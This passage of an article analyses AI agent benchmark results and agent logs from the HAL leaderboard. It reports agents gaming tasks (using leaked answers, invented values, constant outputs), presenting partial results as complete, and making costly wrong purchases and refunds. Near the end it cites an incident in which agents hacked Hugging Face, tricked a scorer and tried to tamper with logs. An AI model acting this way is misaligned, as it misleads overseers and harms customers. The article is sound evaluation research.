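| As in the paper | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 |
| Revised o4-mini scores on USACO | 17 | 4 | 15 | 0.0 |
| Revised USACO, no TAU-bench pairs | 14 | 4 | 15 | +1.1 |
| Revised USACO, Tool Calling pairs for TAU-bench | 14 | 4 | 18 | +1.9 |

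Removing the TAU-bench pairs also brings the average change for the Claude models from −1.4 points to about zero. The last row shouldn't be treated as the correct answer, because choosing replacement runs after seeing their scores makes it easy to get a desired result. The safer conclusion is that HAL found no general tendency for higher effort to lower accuracy. It did find that paying for more reasoning often didn't improve accuracy. On SciCode, for example, o4-mini tripled its output but solved the same number of problems.

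### What repeated runs add

Running each setting several times would help separate the effect of reasoning effort from luck. If all the noise in a 50-task comparison came from variation between runs, five runs at each setting would cut the standard error of the difference from 10 points to about 4.5. But more runs wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 tasks.

The HAL team's five-run study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models in its published version. The team used all 165 public GAIA questions but only 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. To remove deliberate randomness from the models' output, the team set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on the provider's hardware.

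If p is the share of the five runs in which the agent solved a task, the study's consistency score is the average over all tasks of:

**(2p − 1)²**

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 for a task that it always solves or always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest ones. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another attempt under the same conditions, and HAL's single-run pairs can't measure this variation. Token use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, so the completion-token figures for a single pair are noisy too.

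Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models in this study, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Most of these comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the team ran both without reasoning and at medium effort. One model on two benchmarks is limited evidence for a general rule, but the design suits the question better than HAL's because the team ran each setting five times on every task.

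### Effort in newer agents

HAL's website has two comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model newer than any in the 36 pairs. On GAIA with the generalist scaffold, its score fell from 74.5% without reasoning to 70.9% at high effort, but on SWE-bench Verified Mini with SWE-Agent, it rose from 68% to 72%. These differences are six tasks out of 165 and two out of 50, well within the range of chance. The two GAIA runs cost almost the same, at $178 and $180, so the "high" setting may again have added little thinking.

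*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) ran a more controlled test, in which two coding agents, one of them Claude Code, had to find models on their own and submit the code. Each agent ran several times at each effort setting. Higher effort improved performance on some measures but not others. Its clearest effect was to increase token use and the length of the submitted code. At low effort, the median script was 165 lines for Claude Code and 127 for the other agent, and both reached about 260 lines at maximum effort. Measured utility fell as effort rose, presumably because the utility measure penalizes extra tokens and code.

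## Reading agent logs for shortcuts, costly mistakes and broken tests

An agent's logs often show how it reached an answer or why it failed, which its accuracy and cost don't. HAL has far more logs than a research team could read, so Kapoor and colleagues searched them with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses a language model to find behaviour that the user describes.

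### How the search worked

The team loaded 2,184 logs into Docent from four benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline. Twelve model settings on each benchmark should have produced 2,316 logs, so about 6% are missing. All the logs came from task-specific scaffolds. The team didn't include logs from the generalist scaffold, whose runs had the two faults discovered later, the exposed GAIA answers and the ungraded TAU-bench attempts.

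For each benchmark, the team started with a question about each of six behaviours: breaking an instruction, failing to use a tool properly, hitting an obstacle in the environment, correcting a mistake, verifying a result, and gaming the benchmark. They refined these questions into rubrics, the written rules for deciding whether a log shows a behaviour. Most rubrics became decision trees in plain language. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, then read the logs and flagged those that matched a rubric. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so some of the logs it judged were its own.

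On SciCode, for example, an agent counts as verifying its work if it "constructs and passes at least one self-made unit test", a small program that checks a piece of code. On AssistantBench, verification means confirming a result with a second source, and on TAU-bench it means asking the customer a useful clarifying question. The rates for a behaviour therefore can't be compared between benchmarks, even though the label is the same.

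Another team would also need the same rubrics and judge to get comparable numbers. *Transect* (2026) presents a newer tool that applies one set of rubrics and judge settings across many runs, and describes Docent, by contrast, as a tool for exploring logs interactively.

### How reliable the flags are

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of flagged logs by hand for three rubrics. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, all 31 flags for verification on CORE-Bench, and 94% of 36 flags for broken instructions on TAU-bench. These shares measure precision, or how often a flag is right. The samples are small, so the true precision could be about 90% even for the rubric where all 31 flags were correct.

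The paper's text names SciCode as the third benchmark in this check, but the results are for TAU-bench, so no SciCode rubric has a published precision. The gaming rubric has no published precision on any benchmark, although it covers the behaviour described in the paper's most striking claims.

For one AssistantBench rubric, the team also compared GPT-5's decisions with those of Claude Sonnet 4 and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If both models flagged half the logs, a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on 91% of them. This is good agreement, but two models can make the same mistake.

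The team did not measure how many cases the judge missed, so the true number could be well above what Docent found. Measuring this would require reading unflagged logs, which takes much longer than confirming a flag because the behaviour could be anywhere in the log.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting credit for a task without doing the work the task should test. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's correct answer online, either on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, or in an arXiv paper. That is about 2% of the AssistantBench rollouts.

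In their abstract, they describe agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". The three examples that they publish are milder:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for dog genome files when a Google search led it to a Hugging Face page with its exact question. It recognised the page as a benchmark task and went back to searching for the files.
- In another rollout, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for a place to eat near a park in Connecticut that was still open at 11pm. At step 16 of 20, it found the question in a dataset with the answer, McDonald's. It noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, then planned a search to check the restaurant's location and opening hours.
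- GPT-4.1 found the name of the correct paintball park in a summary of a paper. It could not confirm the park's location and submitted a blank answer.

In two of the three examples, the agent did not use the answer, but the paper doesn't report how many of the eight agents submitted the answer they had found. The excerpts also don't show an agent setting out to find the benchmark. In *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, a talk about the HAL results, Kirgis (2025) also describes the dataset appearing in a web search.

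The leak is still a problem for the benchmark because an agent with web access can find the answers by accident, and it gets the same score whether it worked out the answer or copied it. Evaluators could reduce the risk by blocking pages that contain the benchmark or keeping the test questions private.

Agents also guessed answers on AssistantBench. After a review website blocked it, o4-mini answered a question from what it called "external knowledge". Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed ten years of snowfall figures, found only some of them, and presented its result as if it covered all ten years. Kapoor and colleagues write that guessing from common patterns raised some agents' accuracy on this benchmark.

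On CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to run a paper's code and report the results, some agents got their answers in other ways. In one rollout, o4-mini could not run the full simulations for a paper comparing two methods of scheduling computing jobs, so it gave "best-guess answers" based on how such methods typically behave. In another, it looked for a chart's axis label in the source code instead of producing the chart. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors with a script and put invented values in it.

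The SciCode examples are similar. One task was to write a program that calculates Chern numbers, a quantity from physics, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote one that always returned a grid of zeros. In other runs, Gemini replaced calculated quantities with constants, and DeepSeek V3 added invented values for its program to use if the real calculation failed.

Some of these examples are more serious than others. An axis label copied from the code may well be correct, while a grid of zeros is unlikely to pass any reasonable test. Kapoor and colleagues report "multiple instances" of invented values on CORE-Bench and SciCode, but they don't report how many there were or how many earned credit. Their results show that agents attempt shortcuts, but not how much the shortcuts raised scores.

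### Costly mistakes

Kapoor and colleagues list eight mistakes from the TAU-bench Airline logs that would have cost a real airline or its customers money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, using the wrong payment method. In another run, it paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the purchase. GPT-5 failed to charge $50 for an extra bag, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100.

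The benchmark scores each of these rollouts zero, the same as if the agent had wrongly declined to act. Suppose two agents each fail 20 of 50 tasks. One hands all 20 customers to a human, while the other makes 20 wrong purchases. Both score 60%, but an airline would much rather deploy the first agent. Web benchmarks have the same problem, because an agent that leaves a question blank scores the same as one that leaks a user's card details while trying to answer.

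Kapoor and colleagues write that agents "often" take actions that would be catastrophic in real use, but they give no rate. All eight of their examples come from TAU-bench Few Shot, a scaffold the team later excluded because its prompts contained test examples. The leak probably helped the agents more than it harmed them, so the examples are still evidence that these models can take such actions. But they are poor evidence of how often the models would do so with a valid scaffold.

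Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from the tasks, almost half of which have known errors. The simulated customer, a language model, can depart from its instructions too. A reader would have to check each case against those instructions before blaming the agent.

### Faults in the tests

The search also exposed faults in the evaluations. TAU-bench's official code includes a few-shot agent, whose prompt contains worked examples. Some of these examples were tasks from the test set, so models saw test material in their prompts. The team discovered this data leakage through Docent after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and excluded all of the agent's results from its analysis.

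Kapoor and colleagues argue that automated log analysis is essential because accuracy scores alone would never have revealed the leak. They are right about the scores, but comparing the example file with the test set before the first run would also have revealed it, with almost no effort. The paper described the problem in October 2025, but the results stayed on the public leaderboard until 8 December, according to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

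On AssistantBench, agents received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the Browser-Use scaffold's were to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 followed the scaffold's instructions when it could not identify the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island during a certain period, and explained at length what was missing. The grader ignored the mark and scored the explanation as a wrong answer.

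According to the paper, this lowered both accuracy and precision (here, the share of submitted answers that are correct). The effect on precision is clear, but accuracy should change little, because a blank answer also scores zero.

AssistantBench's instruction not to guess probably lowered accuracy. Some models, including Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because they weren't sure they had enough evidence. Kapoor and colleagues think such instructions belong in the scaffold, where an evaluator can change them without changing the task.

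Agents often ran into obstacles in the environment, such as browser crashes, missing software packages and search requests blocked by rate limits. The table gives the share of failed and successful rollouts in which the judge flagged each kind of problem.

| Benchmark | Broken instruction (failed / successful) | Tool failure (failed / successful) | Environmental barrier (failed / successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
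| AssistantBench | 67.0% / 44.7% | 32.1% / 24.5% | 56.4% / 2.3% |
| SciCode | 10.5% / 0% | 97.7% / 100% | 43.8% / 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 62.8% / 28.1% | 89.7% / 83.9% | 40.3% / 10.6% |

Environmental barriers appeared in 40% to 56% of failed rollouts, but they didn't necessarily cause all those failures. On SciCode, 28% of successful rollouts had one too. On CORE-Bench, a broken environment is hard to separate from a hard task, because installing a paper's software is part of what the benchmark tests. Under the rubric, a barrier is supposed to be an obstacle that the agent could not get past, but Opus 4.5 with Claude Code later solved 42 of 44 CORE-Bench tasks, so a better agent could probably have gotten past most of the obstacles there.

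Tool failures are even less useful for explaining why agents fail. On SciCode, the rubric flags any rollout with at least one tool error, and nearly all rollouts had one. The agents that succeeded had recovered from their errors or worked around them.

### Which behaviours go with success

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether agents that verified their work or corrected mistakes were more likely to succeed. They excluded TAU-bench because of the leak, leaving 1,634 logs.

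The researchers had to define success differently from the leaderboard. On SciCode, so few agents solved whole problems that the researchers counted a rollout as successful if the agent solved any part of one. On AssistantBench, they required a score of 0.75 and excluded rollouts in which the agent gave no answer. The success rates in the next table are therefore higher than the leaderboard's for these two benchmarks.

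| Benchmark | Success with / without verification | Ratio | Success with / without self-correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 76.7% / 55.3% | 1.39 | 75.6% / 51.6% | 1.47 |
| SciCode | 50.2% / 26.9% | 1.87 | 48.3% / 31.4% | 1.54 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 30.0% / 26.5% | 1.13 | 28.8% / 9.7% | 2.97 |

Agents that verified their work succeeded 1.13 to 1.87 times as often as those that didn't. Agents that corrected themselves succeeded 1.47 to 2.97 times as often as those that didn't, although the paper's text gives a range of 1.5 to 4.

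These ratios don't show that telling an agent to check its work would help. For example, suppose that verification has no effect at all. A strong model succeeds in 60% of its rollouts and verifies its work in 80% of them, while a weak model succeeds in 20% and verifies in 20%. If each model makes 100 attempts, the results are:

- **With verification:** 80 strong and 20 weak attempts, with 48 + 4 = 52 successes, or 52%.
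- **Without verification:** 20 strong and 80 weak attempts, with 12 + 16 = 28 successes, or 28%.

The ratio is 1.86, almost the same as SciCode's, even though verification had no effect. Easy tasks could produce the same pattern because they leave an agent more time to check its answer.

Kapoor and colleagues address this in the conference version of the paper with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each behaviour is related to success while holding other factors constant:

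**log odds of success = benchmark + model + task + number of messages + flagged behaviours**

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the regression, verification multiplies the odds by 1.87 (95% interval 1.39 to 2.53) and self-correction by 1.58 (1.21 to 2.07). An agent with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1, so multiplying them by 1.87 raises its chance to 65%. The paper confuses odds with probability when it describes such effects as roughly doubling or halving the probability of success.

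The table of these results is titled "Causal inference results", which is too strong. The regression accounts for differences between models and between tasks, but not for what happened earlier in the same rollout. An agent that has made little progress may never have a solution to verify, so earlier progress could lead to both verification and success.

The rubrics create a similar problem because they define some behaviours partly by their success. On SciCode, an agent counts as having verified its code only if the code passes the agent's own test. Self-correction counts only if the correction works. The comparison group for self-correction also mixes agents that failed to fix a mistake with agents that had nothing to fix.

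The clearest case is the AssistantBench rubric for environmental barriers. It flags a rollout only if the agent never gave a final answer, and excludes rollouts that reached the 20-step limit or kept repeating a failed action. An agent that gives no answer can't score, which explains why the judge flagged barriers about 25 times as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones. The judge also flagged 2.3% of successful rollouts, probably in error, since those agents must have given an answer.

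The 56.4% figure for failed rollouts is more useful than the ratio. If the judge was right, more than half of AssistantBench failures ended in something like a browser crash, and the benchmark's scores would depend heavily on how stable Browser-Use was. The team did not check this rubric by hand, so it would be worth confirming a sample of the crashes.

In their limitations section, Kapoor and colleagues describe a better way to test whether an error caused a failure. An evaluator would save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error, and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeded, the error had mattered, but if it failed anyway, the error had only hidden another one. The team did not have the computing budget to do this.

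### Later evidence from logs

Evaluators can't always trust logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents worked to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. A model's written reasoning can also omit a shortcut it took, so evaluators need to check its recorded actions as well.

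Logs are especially useful when a task has no automatic grader. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers may have been biased, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

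The logs helped explain the rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half their model credits unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and scaffold, they saw nearly all the same problems.
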